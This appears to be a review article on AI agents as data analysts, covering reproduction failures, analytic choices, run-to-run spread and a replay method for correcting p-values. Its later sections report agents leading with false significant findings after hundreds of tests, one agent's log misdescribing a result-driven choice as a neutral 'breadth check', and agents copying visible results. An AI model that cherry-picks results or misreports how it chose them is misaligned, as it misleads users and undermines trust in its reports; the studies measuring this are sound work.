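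The runs behind the 39.4% average varied widely. Two of five Codex runs reproduced nearly every number, while two others reproduced almost none. Alizadeh and colleagues think the successful runs may have happened to match the estimation routine and rounding of Stata, the statistics program that Brady and Finnigan used. The agents also had the published results to aim for.

Matching to three decimal places is a strict standard, and an agent can miss it for trivial reasons such as rounding. When given the least information, the agents got both the sign and the significance right for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex) of the coefficients, and for more than 91% once they had a description of the model. A reader could often have relied on either agent for the direction of an association, but not for its size.

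When Alizadeh and colleagues examined the misses, they traced the persistent ones mainly to choices that neither the paper nor its supplement documents:

- what to do with the code 999,996, which stands for "no answer" in the household income variable of the 1996 survey
- how to fill in self-employment for people outside the labour force
- how to merge the education categories, which differ between the 1996 and 2006 surveys, into three levels
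- which country to use as the baseline for comparing countries

If 99 households earn 30,000 each and one gives no answer, an analyst who leaves the missing-income code in place gets an average income of about 39,700. In a regression, the few enormous values dominate the income variable, so it no longer separates rich from poor respondents and fails as a control. The output still lists a coefficient for income, and the sample looks larger than it should because it includes people who gave no income. An analyst who spots the code still has to decide whether to exclude those respondents or estimate their incomes.

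Different runs made these choices differently, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents for each outcome. This happened even though the instructions supplied details missing from the paper, such as the names of the survey columns and a way to match country codes between the two surveys. Brady and Finnigan's code resolves all four of these silent decisions, which an analyst makes in the code and leaves out of the written report.

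Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, found the same problem in a larger sample, so it is not limited to one paper that could be unusually badly documented. They used 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. They gave seven combinations of model and harness the data, a description of the methods and empty versions of the results tables, but no code or results. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them. The best combination got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced and the worst for 78%, while guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%.

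The discrepancies came most often from the papers' own descriptions, which left out or misstated something in the code, and next most often from mistakes by the agents. A language model traced these causes, so the ranking is less certain than the scores, but some of the individual cases are clear. One dataset stored party membership as numbers, and the paper did not say which number meant Democrat. Claude Code assumed 100, but the correct number was 200. In another study, Claude Code counted the survey answers A1 and A2 as support for the Democrats, but the paper's analysis had used A4 and A5. A different agent guessed correctly both times.

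A wrong guess of this kind can be invisible in the results. If a file contains only two parties and the analyst swaps them, a simple regression gives a party coefficient with the same size, standard error and p-value but the opposite sign, which reverses the conclusion.

Kohler and colleagues also ran two of the agents again on 20 of the papers. Overall accuracy was similar each time, but about half of the individual coefficients differed between runs by more than the original study's 95% margin of error. Not all of this variation comes from choices about records and measures, because the agents also wrote the models from scratch each time. Still, a single run from a written description is not enough to establish the coefficients.

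### Repeated errors in a clinical cohort

Rerunning an agent can expose an undocumented choice if the agent chooses differently each time, but not if it repeats the same mistake, as happened in a study of data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset on 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration and compared its work with a validated analysis. One outcome was the time until a patient could read at least 70 letters on an eye chart, and the correct cohort for this outcome contained 5,978 eyes.

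When Claude received only the clinical aims and wrote its own analysis plan, seven of nine runs used 5,794 eyes, which was 184 too few. These included all six runs in two of the three product versions tested. The researchers traced the error in those six runs to a strict inequality, such as "below 50" where "50 or below" was meant. The code ran without any warning, and comparing the six runs would not have revealed the error because they all used the same wrong cohort.

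The mistake barely affected the main result here. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, whichever cohort it used. That is reassuring about this outcome, but it also means that a reader could not tell from the median that eyes were missing. The same mistake would matter more in a study where many patients score exactly at the threshold, or where those patients respond differently to treatment.

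A good written plan did not guarantee a correct cohort, and the run with the vaguest plan selected the right 5,978 eyes. But when the researchers supplied their own detailed plan, seven of the eight runs that finished had the right number of eyes, so spelling out the cohort's boundary seems to help.

The analysis required splitting each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row for each. In the eighth run, the agent produced 83,088 rows, while the validated analysis had 35,949. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients by how soon they reach the outcome, from 0.749 to 0.867. The faulty model would therefore have looked better to a reader. In the same run, the agent reversed the direction of another result, and in its summary it described better initial vision as "paradoxically" linked to a shorter period of good vision.

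Wu and colleagues tested one model on one already cleaned dataset. Newer models may avoid this mistake, but they would have more chances to make others with less clean data.

### The samples and measures that agents prefer

Even when agents make no mistakes, they tend to favour some choices over others. Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their two agents the same open-ended task as the human immigration teams. They ran each agent 20 times with neutral instructions and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. Half of the Claude Code runs and 30% of the Codex runs used the 13 countries from Brady and Finnigan's paper in at least one model, compared with 25% of the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only 10% of the Claude Code runs and 5% of the Codex runs did. The prompt told the agents to focus on "advanced welfare-state democracies",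 which may partly explain their narrower choice of countries.

The agents also measured immigration differently from each other. Claude Code's main models usually included both the share of foreign-born residents and yearly migration, while Codex entered them one at a time. None of the 342 human models used both as the main measures. With both in the model, the coefficient for the foreign-born share compares countries that have different shares but the same yearly migration. A model with the share alone estimates a different quantity, although a report could describe either as "the effect of immigration".

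Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams', but they were distributed differently when the survey questions were combined into a single scale. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions, whereas the human teams followed a variety of theories about which questions belonged in it.

Of the choices that Alizadeh and colleagues tracked, 32 appeared in the human models but in no run of either agent, including the use of data from Hungary, Poland and four other Eastern European countries. Rerunning both agents 20 times would therefore give a range of results that leaves out samples some human researchers considered reasonable.

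## Choosing the model

Two analysts with the same cleaned file and outcome measure can report different estimates and p-values because each has to choose a model. They decide which controls to include, what shape of relationship to assume, whether to work in days, months or years, and how to calculate the standard error.

### Controls and fixed effects

Suppose a second school has no lottery, and its head gives tutoring to the pupils with the lowest autumn scores.

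| Group | Autumn score → summer score |
|---|---|
| No tutoring | 60→62, 70→70, 70→74, 80→82 |
| Tutoring | 35→45, 45→53, 45→57, 55→65 |

In the summer, the tutored pupils averaged 55 points and the others 72, so a regression with no control gives an estimate of −17 (p = 0.03). But the tutored pupils had scored 25 points lower in the autumn. As in the first school, controlling for the autumn score adds that gap to the estimate, which becomes +8 (p = 0.03). An analyst could therefore use the same eight pupils to report either that tutoring significantly lowered scores or that it significantly raised them.

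The second analyst has the better case, because the head chose pupils by their autumn scores. Other controls would make the estimate worse. If tutoring leads pupils to do more homework, controlling for homework removes part of the effect the head wants to measure. *When AI Analysts Disagree* reports a similar problem in one of ten published studies that AI agents reanalysed. Several of that study's controls dated from after the policy change it examined, and without the controls the typical estimate was about half the published one.

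Fixed effects are controls that give each group, such as a school or a country, its own baseline, so that the estimate comes from comparisons within groups. The analyst has to choose the groups. Another of the ten studies had a randomly assigned treatment, but its fixed effects did not account for an existing difference between subgroups. When the agents redrew the random assignment with no effect built in, the published model still produced an average estimate about four-fifths the size of the reported one. Finer fixed effects brought this false effect to zero and cut the estimate from the real data by about 40%.

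### Functional form and time unit

The +8 in the tutoring example also depends on the assumption that parallel straight lines fit both groups. The regression uses this assumption to compare groups whose autumn scores do not overlap, since the highest score among the tutored pupils was 55 and the lowest among the others was 60. If weak pupils tend to catch up even without tutoring, +8 is too high.

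A model's functional form is the shape it assumes for the data. For a trend over time, an analyst can fit a straight line to the values, which assumes a constant change in units, or to their logarithms, which assumes a constant percentage change. If a value halves each year, from 100 to 50 to 25, the line through the values falls by 37.5 a year, or 64% of the average value. The line through the logarithms has a slope of −0.69, which analysts often read as −69%. The actual fall was 50% a year. These percentages are nearly the same when changes are small, but if a report gives only "the average yearly change", readers can't tell which one it used.

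A third method is to average the relative changes from one period to the next, but the result can depend greatly on the time unit. If a broker's share of trading alternates between 40% and 50%, it has no trend, but the relative changes are +25% and −20%, which average +2.5%. An analyst with yearly data would report growth of 2.5% a year. If the share alternated daily instead, an analyst who multiplied the average by 250 trading days would report 625% a year.

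### Standard errors

The method for calculating the standard error does not affect the estimate, but it can change the p-value substantially. Suppose a city provides tutoring in 20 of its 40 schools and tests 50 pupils in every school. Scores have a standard deviation of 15, and tutored pupils score 2 points higher. The textbook formula treats the 2,000 pupils as independent and gives a standard error of 0.67 and a p-value of 0.003. But pupils in the same school share teachers and neighbourhoods. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, the standard error should be about 2.4 times as large, and the p-value rises to about 0.2. Clustered standard errors make this correction, provided that the analyst clusters at the level of treatment assignment, which here is the school.

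One of the studies in *When AI Analysts Disagree* had clustered at a finer level than the one at which treatment was assigned. When the agents clustered by the areas that had received the treatment, its p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.150. The effect kept its published sign in 95% of the alternative specifications. According to the text of one paper, clustering at the assignment level did not change the results, but every headline specification lost significance when the agents tried it.

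Competent analysts can also disagree about the right method. In the study with the randomised treatment, a test that redraws the random assignment gave the published model a p-value of 0.229. A bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the fitted model, kept the p-value below 0.05. The AI model that ran the main assessment treated the first method as decisive, while two other AI models chose the second.

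### Counting the paths

One analysis can involve several such choices. Menkveld and colleagues listed seven common ones for a hypothesis about market efficiency that 164 human teams had tested. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and compared 158 runs with the human teams.

Two of the seven choices concern how to measure efficiency. If prices follow a random walk, the variance of twenty-day returns should be twenty times that of one-day returns, and a variance ratio tests this. Autocorrelation measures whether one return helps to predict the next, and under a random walk it should be zero.

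| Choice | Options | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove trades near the open and close | 2 | 24% did | None did |
| Exclude certain days | 2 | 16% did | 1% did |
| Outliers | 3 (keep, remove, cap) | 66% kept them | All kept them |
| Time unit | 4 (day, week, month, year) | 32% day, 45% year | 1% day, 75% year |
| Trend model | 3 (trend line, relative changes, log differences) | 36% trend line, 58% relative changes | All trend line |
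| Efficiency measure | 2 (variance ratio, autocorrelation) | 63% variance ratio | 71% variance ratio |
| Return horizons | 5 pairs | 10% day and month | 67% day and month |

The number of paths is 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440. Huang and colleagues show that a simpler hypothesis, about the share of trading that brokers do for clients, has 288 paths. It needs no efficiency measure or return horizons but adds a choice of units. Each further yes-or-no choice would double the number of paths for either hypothesis.

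The count includes some poor analyses, such as those that average daily relative changes. When Huang and colleagues recalculated every human team's result from its choices on the list, a tenth of the estimates for market efficiency were falls of more than 13,000% a year. The teams themselves reported far less extreme results, perhaps because they had noticed such estimates and dealt with them. The list also omits some choices. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices that researchers recovered from one set of AI analyses did not fit the fixed list they were using.

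### GPT-5.2 and the human teams

The table suggests that GPT-5.2 varies its analysis much less than people do. The extremes of its estimates support this, but the middle half gives more mixed evidence.

| Hypothesis | Width of middle half, GPT-5.2 / humans | Width of middle 80%, GPT-5.2 / humans |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 / 6.7 | 7.5 / 27.3 |
| Trading cost on market orders | 8.4 / 7.5 | 25.7 / 28.4 |
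| Clients' share of volume | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 3.7 |
| Clients' trading cost | 5.9 / 5.9 | 16.2 / 27.1 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 4.1 / 0.8 | 120.2 / 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 / 21.4 | 11.5 / 248.5 |

(All widths are in percentage points a year.)

The middle 80% of the estimates was narrower for GPT-5.2 on five of the six hypotheses, but the middle half was clearly narrower on only three. The sixth hypothesis, on clients' use of market orders, should have been easy to test because the data mark those orders. The listed choices do not explain the spread, because the middle half shrank to nothing when Huang and colleagues recalculated the results from those choices alone. The spread may arise because the marker exists only from November 2009. A script that treated the missing earlier values as "no market orders" would find an enormous increase in their use.

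Some of the narrowness comes from the experiment's design. The trading data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 wrote its code from a description and a few sample rows, and a separate program ran it. A model that cannot see the data has little reason to remove outliers. Its prompt also required it to process the files month by month, which may have discouraged daily analysis. The human teams described their own choices in a survey, but a separate GPT-5.2 process classified the AI scripts by picking the closest option on the list. This would hide any differences between scripts assigned the same option.

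The comparison itself also has a problem. O’Donovan (2026), in discussion slides also titled *AI “Errors”*, points out that 164 teams differ in skill, taste and incentives, while 158 runs of one model differ only by chance. He likens the runs to one judge passing sentence on different days, who will be more consistent than 164 judges. Huang and colleagues found similar choices in three other OpenAI models, but a fairer comparison would include models from several companies.

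Results with a narrower spread are also not necessarily closer to the truth. In the recalculated results, market efficiency rose 3.5% a year in the median GPT-5.2 run and fell 4.8% a year for the median human team. The difference came mostly from the trend model. Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a departure from human practice but acknowledge that some departures are improvements. For example, GPT-5.2 never averaged daily relative changes, so it avoided a bias that affected many human paths. O'Donovan suggests keeping the word "error" for clear mistakes, such as wrong units or broken code.

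### 150 agents and six market questions

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 Claude Code agents work directly with ten years of trades and quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Of these agents, 100 used the Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 used Opus 4.6. Each worked in a sealed environment, because in trial runs some agents had found and read one another's reports. Gao and Xiao asked the agents for the average yearly change in six aspects of the market.

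| Question | Median estimate (% a year) | Width of middle half (points) | Choice that explained most of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.1 | 2.4 | Absolute or signed measure (17%) |
| Quoted spread | −6.2 | 0.4 | Values or logarithms (88%) |
| Realised spread | 4.8 | 5.3 | Weighting of trades (14%) |
| Volume | 5.8 | 10.7 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | 3.1 | 0.5 | Values or logarithms (21%) |
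| Price impact | −10.3 | 10.3 | Measure of impact (62%) |

The volume question was whether daily trading volume had changed. The 90 agents that measured it in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, and the 60 that measured it in shares found a fall of about 4.6% a year. Both are correct, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period, so fewer shares changed hands for more money. Agents within each group almost agreed, with the middle half of the estimates spanning only 0.25 percentage points for dollars and 0.11 for shares.

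The split over market efficiency is harder for a reader to notice. Autocorrelation can be above or below zero, and either departs from a random walk. If it moves from −0.10 to −0.05, its signed value rises but its distance from zero falls. The agents that used autocorrelation differed in whether they took its absolute value, a choice that can come down to a single function in the code. Those that did found a median increase of 1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found a decrease of 0.6%.

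*When AI Analysts Disagree*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, compares this spread with sampling error. The range containing the middle half of the estimates was 0.6 to 15 times the typical agent's standard error, depending on the question, and more than three times for four of the six questions. Sampling error alone would produce a ratio of about 1.35. The standard errors also varied with the agent's choices. About 80% of the agents corrected for correlation between neighbouring days, but the number of days they allowed for ranged from 2 to 252, and 9% of agents made no correction.

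Many of the choices varied with the model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation and every Opus agent used a variance ratio. For the quoted spread, 90% of the Sonnet agents fitted a line to the values and 86% of the Opus agents fitted one to their logarithms. Gao and Xiao call these preferences "empirical styles". A user who switches from one model to the other may therefore change the method without knowing it.

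Gao and Xiao suggest that the spread among AI agents is a plausible lower bound for the spread among human researchers, who would disagree about the same choices and others. For example, 58% of the human teams in the earlier study averaged relative changes, but none of Gao and Xiao's agents did. However, Gao and Xiao had no human results for their own questions, and there is some evidence against a general rule. GPT-5.2's estimates of clients' use of market orders varied more than the human teams' estimates, and in the immigration study Claude Code often combined two measures that no human team had combined. AI agents seem to use fewer methods than people, including some that people don't use.

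### Convergence without better reasons

Gao and Xiao then tested whether feedback would bring the agents' estimates closer together. Each agent received comments from two AI reviewers and revised its report. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of estimates hardly changed, because about as many estimates moved away from the median as towards it.

Next, every agent saw the five reports that the reviewers had rated highest. Four of these used the same kind of measure for price impact. The share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%, and the middle half of the estimates narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1.

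Two of the five reports measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one by the number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to dollars. The overall spread stayed the same. Since the same reports led agents to switch in both directions, Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating examples rather than weighing up the measures. The agreement on price impact probably arose the same way and may also reflect the preferences of the AI reviewers that picked the reports.

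### Whether agreement between copies is evidence

Someone with a single AI report might run the same request five times and feel reassured if the answers match, but the follow-up study shows that this check is weak. When 35 Codex agents were given the six questions, 34 measured volume in shares, whereas 80% of the Opus agents had measured it in dollars. If each new run chooses independently at these rates, five Codex runs will all use shares and find that volume fell about 87% of the time, while five Opus runs will all use dollars and find that it rose about 33% of the time.

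When runs match, an occasional slip, such as a misread column, is unlikely. But the model can still repeat the same error across runs, as it did with the hospital cohort.

Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence. Claude and Codex agents both found that the quoted spread fell by a median of 6.2% a year. The instructions defined that spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, so the agents had little room to measure different things. But models from different companies can still share a tendency. Neither the Claude agents nor the GPT-5.2 runs ever averaged relative changes, and they would have agreed just as much if averaging relative changes had been the better method.

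Making the model less random does not guarantee matching answers either. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, and at zero it should nearly always pick the most likely one. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested six models from three companies with two prompt styles and four temperatures, running each combination ten times, for 480 attempts in total. The task was to analyse 3,718 public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick and test whether departments that made more appointments had a higher reappointment rate.

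Repeated runs sometimes differed even at temperature zero. The estimated slope varied in size and sign across all the runs, but most results were far from significant and so supported the same conclusion. A few could have led a reader to report a real relationship. The prompt specified the regression, so the differences came mainly from earlier steps, such as how the code sorted records and whether it kept those with no department. The models wrote their scripts without inspecting intermediate results, and an agent that could inspect them might have caught some of the discrepancies.

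### Whether better instructions remove the spread

O'Donovan asks of the GPT-5.2 results, "Is this an LLM problem or a prompt problem?" Gao and Xiao's six questions suggest that much of the problem is the prompt. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.4 points for the quoted spread, which the instructions defined, and 10.7 points for "volume", which they left undefined. But the instructions also defined the realised spread, which is roughly what a dealer earns on a trade, and the agents still differed by 5.3 points, partly because nobody had told them whether large trades should count for more than small ones.

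In one task from *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), AI analysts used US election surveys to estimate how watching television news relates to the gap between people's ideological labels and their policy views. The prompt fixed the estimand by naming the exact coefficient to report. Among the runs that passed an AI check of their methods, the estimates still ranged from negative to positive, as the analysts chose different controls, regression methods and standard errors, and combined the survey years differently. Some of this spread came from the experiment's design, which deliberately varied the AI model and the attitude to the hypothesis expressed in the prompt.

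Much fuller instructions did work in a test with the football data, in which Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts one human team's documented specification and let them depart from it where they saw a reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original result, and the choices the document left open did not change the conclusion. However, the test used only one specification, and the New Brunswick results show that a fully stated regression can still give different answers if the data preparation is left open. Similarly, human analysts' estimates in the DACA study moved closer together only when they received a cleaned file.

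Detailed instructions also shift the choice to whoever writes them. A user who asks for dollar volume will get nearly the same answer every time, but only someone who knows that dollar volume and share volume can move in opposite directions would think to specify it. O'Donovan proposes testing prompts that ask for several plausible approaches, or that require the model to discuss outliers and the time unit. Such a prompt could show the user that there was a choice to make, even if it didn't make the answers more alike.

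## Searching through results and choosing one to report

An analyst with 1,440 possible paths can mislead a reader by looking at only a handful of results and reporting the one that stands out. This makes the p-value too small, by an amount that depends on how many results the analyst saw and how strongly they influenced its choice.

### False positives among many tests

A false positive is a statistically significant result where there is no real effect. Suppose tutoring has no effect on anything, and an analyst tests ten outcomes, such as reading, attendance and sleep. Each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. For k independent tests, that chance is 1 − 0.95^k.

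| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

If the analyst reports only that tutoring improved sleep (p = 0.03), the p-value is correct for the sleep test, and anyone who reruns the code will get the same value.

In practice the alternative analyses usually overlap, so each extra test raises the chance of a false positive by less than an independent test at the 5% level would. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011, *False-Positive Psychology*) simulated a typical small psychology experiment with 20 people in each of two groups and no real effect. They drew 15,000 samples for each set of alternative analyses and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

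| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Related outcomes and extra people | 14.4% |
| Related outcomes, extra people and gender | 30.9% |
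| All four | 60.7% |

Testing two outcomes and their average involves three tests, which would give a false-positive rate of 14% if they were independent. The actual rate is 9.5% because the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. These rates assume that the researcher always finds and reports a significant result if there is one, so a researcher who doesn't would have fewer false positives. However, Simmons and colleagues left out many common options, such as dropping participants or choosing among more than two outcomes. An AI analyst with a supplied file cannot recruit more people, but it can usually choose among far more outcomes, controls and subgroups than the simulation allowed.

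One study showed where searching through results can lead. It asked 20 undergraduates to listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and then to give their dates of birth. After controlling for the age of each student's father, the study found that students who had heard the Beatles song were almost a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's date of birth, so this was a false positive, even though the participants were real, the statistical method was legitimate and the write-up was truthful.

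Simmons and colleagues do not think such searching is usually dishonest. They looked at about 30 psychology articles and found that researchers had discarded reaction times as "too fast" if they were below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other cut-offs. Any of these is justifiable, so researchers who hope for a significant result can easily persuade themselves that the cut-off producing one is the best.

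### One analysis can be enough

Researchers often answer this criticism by saying that they ran only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that one test is enough to cause the problem if different data would have led to a different test. They doubt that most researchers run many tests and report the best result. They think a researcher more often looks at the data and picks one sensible analysis, but would have picked another, equally sensible one if the data had been different.

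Suppose a school tutors pupils in four equally large year groups, and the tutoring has no effect. The analyst plots the gains, sees that the gap between tutored and untutored pupils is widest in Year 9, and runs a single test on Year 9. The analysis log would contain one plot and one p-value, but the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%, the same as if the analyst had run all four tests and kept the smallest p-value.

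An analyst who fixes a hypothesis in advance can still choose which result to report, because a hypothesis can usually be tested in many ways. Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths test depending on whether its questions are about health care or the military. If the pattern appeared only among men, it would still seem to confirm the hypothesis, because the researcher could explain that men are more ideological. The same would be true of a pattern found only among women, which the researcher could explain by saying that women are more sensitive to context.

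One of Gelman and Loken's real examples is a study of men's arm size and views on redistributing wealth. Among American students, the link the researchers were looking for was not significant when the analysis included all the survey questions. It became significant when they dropped two questions that correlated weakly with the others and may have sounded odd to Americans. Gelman and Loken accept that dropping the questions may have made perfect sense, but the decision depended on the data. In a 2018 blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, Gelman adds that cleaning and coding the data create the same problem as choosing the model.

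Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for what they would have done with data they never had, because a p-value is a statement about hypothetical repetitions of the study, and anyone who relies on one has to care what the analyst would have done in those repetitions. They also say that the problem is much smaller when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

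With human researchers, the argument has to stop there, but with an AI analyst somebody can run the experiment.

### Findings in data without effects

*The era of the statisticAIn?* describes a small informal test in which Kucharski gave Claude Code a file on 100 invented people, with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours that were all random noise, and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). When Kucharski pointed out that it had compared a lot of things, Claude applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying the p-value by the number of tests it had run (roughly 25). This gave 0.475, and Claude withdrew the finding.

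In a new session with the same file, the AI reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001) and suggested reasons why. Multiplying that p-value by 25 gives 0.0025, which is still significant, so the correction that exposed the other false finding would not have exposed this one.

In a much larger test, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants at four sites. The trial measured nine outcomes, including employment, earnings and distress, 6 and 12 months after the programme. The programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers specified the type of regression and standard error but let the agent choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and any extra controls. In the prompt, they wrote that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate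 its next study" and told the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

GPT-6-Luna led with a significant result in 98% of its reports, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. All these findings were false, although the analyses themselves worked properly. In a related experiment, analyses that GPT-6-Luna had chosen gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time when Gunsilius and colleagues ran them on new datasets without effects.

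The models probably differ more in how readily they lead with a significant result than in how often they could find one. In the reports that led with a significant result, both Claude models and GPT-6.1-Sol typically said they had run more than 300 tests. With that many tests, some p-value will almost always fall below 0.05, so Opus could probably have led with a significant finding far more often than it did.

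The prompt asked for a finding, and someone who asks "did the programme work?" might get fewer false findings. But false findings were also common with real data, so the use of simulated data does not explain them. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published experiments, on a workplace wellness scheme, financial information for mothers and ethical shopping. In the first two they reassigned the treatment at random, and in the third they added a fictitious treatment, so any effect the agent found was false. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97% of 102 such datasets.

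### Replaying the agent to correct the p-value

By restarting the agent on altered data, Gunsilius and colleagues measure how much more often it picks an analysis when that analysis gives a small p-value. Their correction has five steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset in the normal way, reports one result with a p-value, u, and saves a program that runs only the chosen analysis.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, for example a tenth of the participants each time.
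3. The saved program runs on every subsample. The researcher sorts the subsamples into a favourable group, where the chosen analysis gives a p-value of u or less, and an unfavourable group, where it gives a larger one.
4. The researcher restarts the agent on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt. Each of these replays chooses its own analysis, describes it, and only then compares it with the original.
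5. The researcher calculates how often the replays picked the original analysis in the favourable group (a1) and in the unfavourable group (a0).

The corrected p-value is

H(u) = u·a1 / (u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0).

Suppose the agent reported p = 0.03 and, in the replays, picked the same analysis in 60% of the favourable subsamples and 30% of the unfavourable ones. Imagine 1,000 datasets with no real effect. The analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 or less in 30 of them, and the agent would report it in 60% of these, which is 18. It would report it in 30% of the other 970, which is 291. A reader would see this analysis 309 times, 18 of them with a p-value of 0.03 or less. The corrected p-value is 18 divided by 309, or 0.058, which is no longer significant.

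If the agent picks the analysis equally often in both groups, a1 and a0 cancel out and the p-value stays at 0.03. If it picks the analysis only when the result is favourable, a0 is zero and the corrected p-value is 1, however small the original was.

The subsamples never contain the same participant twice. The usual bootstrap draws people with replacement, which creates duplicates that an agent might notice and react to. In early trials, agents noticed when the documented sample size differed from the number of rows in the file and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so Gunsilius and colleagues updated the documentation for each subsample.

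### The same result under three selection rules

A reader cannot make this correction from the report alone, as one of their experiments shows. They gave GPT-6-Luna 108 regressions on immigration and support for welfare and told it which rule to follow when choosing one. On the full data, three of the rules led to the same regression, with a p-value of 0.026.

| Rule for choosing the regression | Corrected p-value from replays | Exact corrected p-value |
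|---|---|---|
| Report one named regression, whatever it shows | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the regression with the most negative result | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The exact values come from applying each rule mechanically to 20,000 subsamples, which was possible because the rules were known. The replays came close to these values. An analyst following any of the rules could have handed over the same code and number, although the result is decent evidence under one rule and almost none under another.

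### How well the correction works

Using 640 replays per dataset, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of significant findings from 98% to 5.1% on the trial data without effects. On the data from published experiments, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. Because the replays only estimate a1 and a0, Gunsilius and colleagues counted a result as significant only if a cautious upper bound on the corrected p-value was below 0.05.

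These rates are close to the intended 5%, but the correction was often based on little information. In the simulated trial, replays picked the original analysis in only about 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the unfavourable ones. For 19 of the 99 usable datasets, no replay picked it. The method then gives no estimate and treats the result as not significant, which avoids a false positive but leaves the user with little information.

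A corrected open-ended search is also less likely to detect a real effect than a test fixed in advance. When Gunsilius and colleagues built a programme effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment into their data, the fixed test detected it in 79% of datasets, while the corrected result was significant in 49.5%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. Without the correction, the agent reported a significant result every time, but in 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, it picked an outcome that the programme had not changed.

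### Immigration and the minimum wage

Gunsilius and colleagues then applied the method to real questions. In the immigration task, GPT-6-Luna received a think tank's request to "lead with the most compelling finding" and chose the question about the unemployed (p = 0.012). After running the first of its six regressions, it described the other five in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model".

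The replays contradict this description. The agent picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples but only 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so its choice depended partly on the results. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.030, about 2.4 times the original, and the result remains significant even at the upper bound. The corrected p-value does not measure how unusual the estimate is among other defensible analyses; the m-value is used for that.

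The minimum-wage prompt also included a request for the most compelling finding. GPT-6-Luna analysed Card and Krueger's full data on 410 restaurants and reported that the minimum-wage increase had raised employment by about three full-time-equivalent staff per restaurant, not counting managers (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger had published a similar regression with an estimate of 2.3 staff and a p-value of 0.055.

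| Agent | Reported p-value | Same analysis, favourable subsamples | Same analysis, unfavourable subsamples | Corrected p-value (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.043 (0.052) |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 0.051 (0.058) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 0.053 (0.062) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.041 (0.042) |

All three GPT models were more likely to choose their analysis when it looked significant, and none of their results remains significant at the upper bound. Claude Sonnet 5.5's result is the only one of the four that remains significant, even though it had the largest p-value before the correction, because Sonnet's choice did not depend on the p-value. In 97% of its replays, Sonnet openly declined to lead with the most compelling result. On the full data, it explained that picking the smallest p-value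 from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence.

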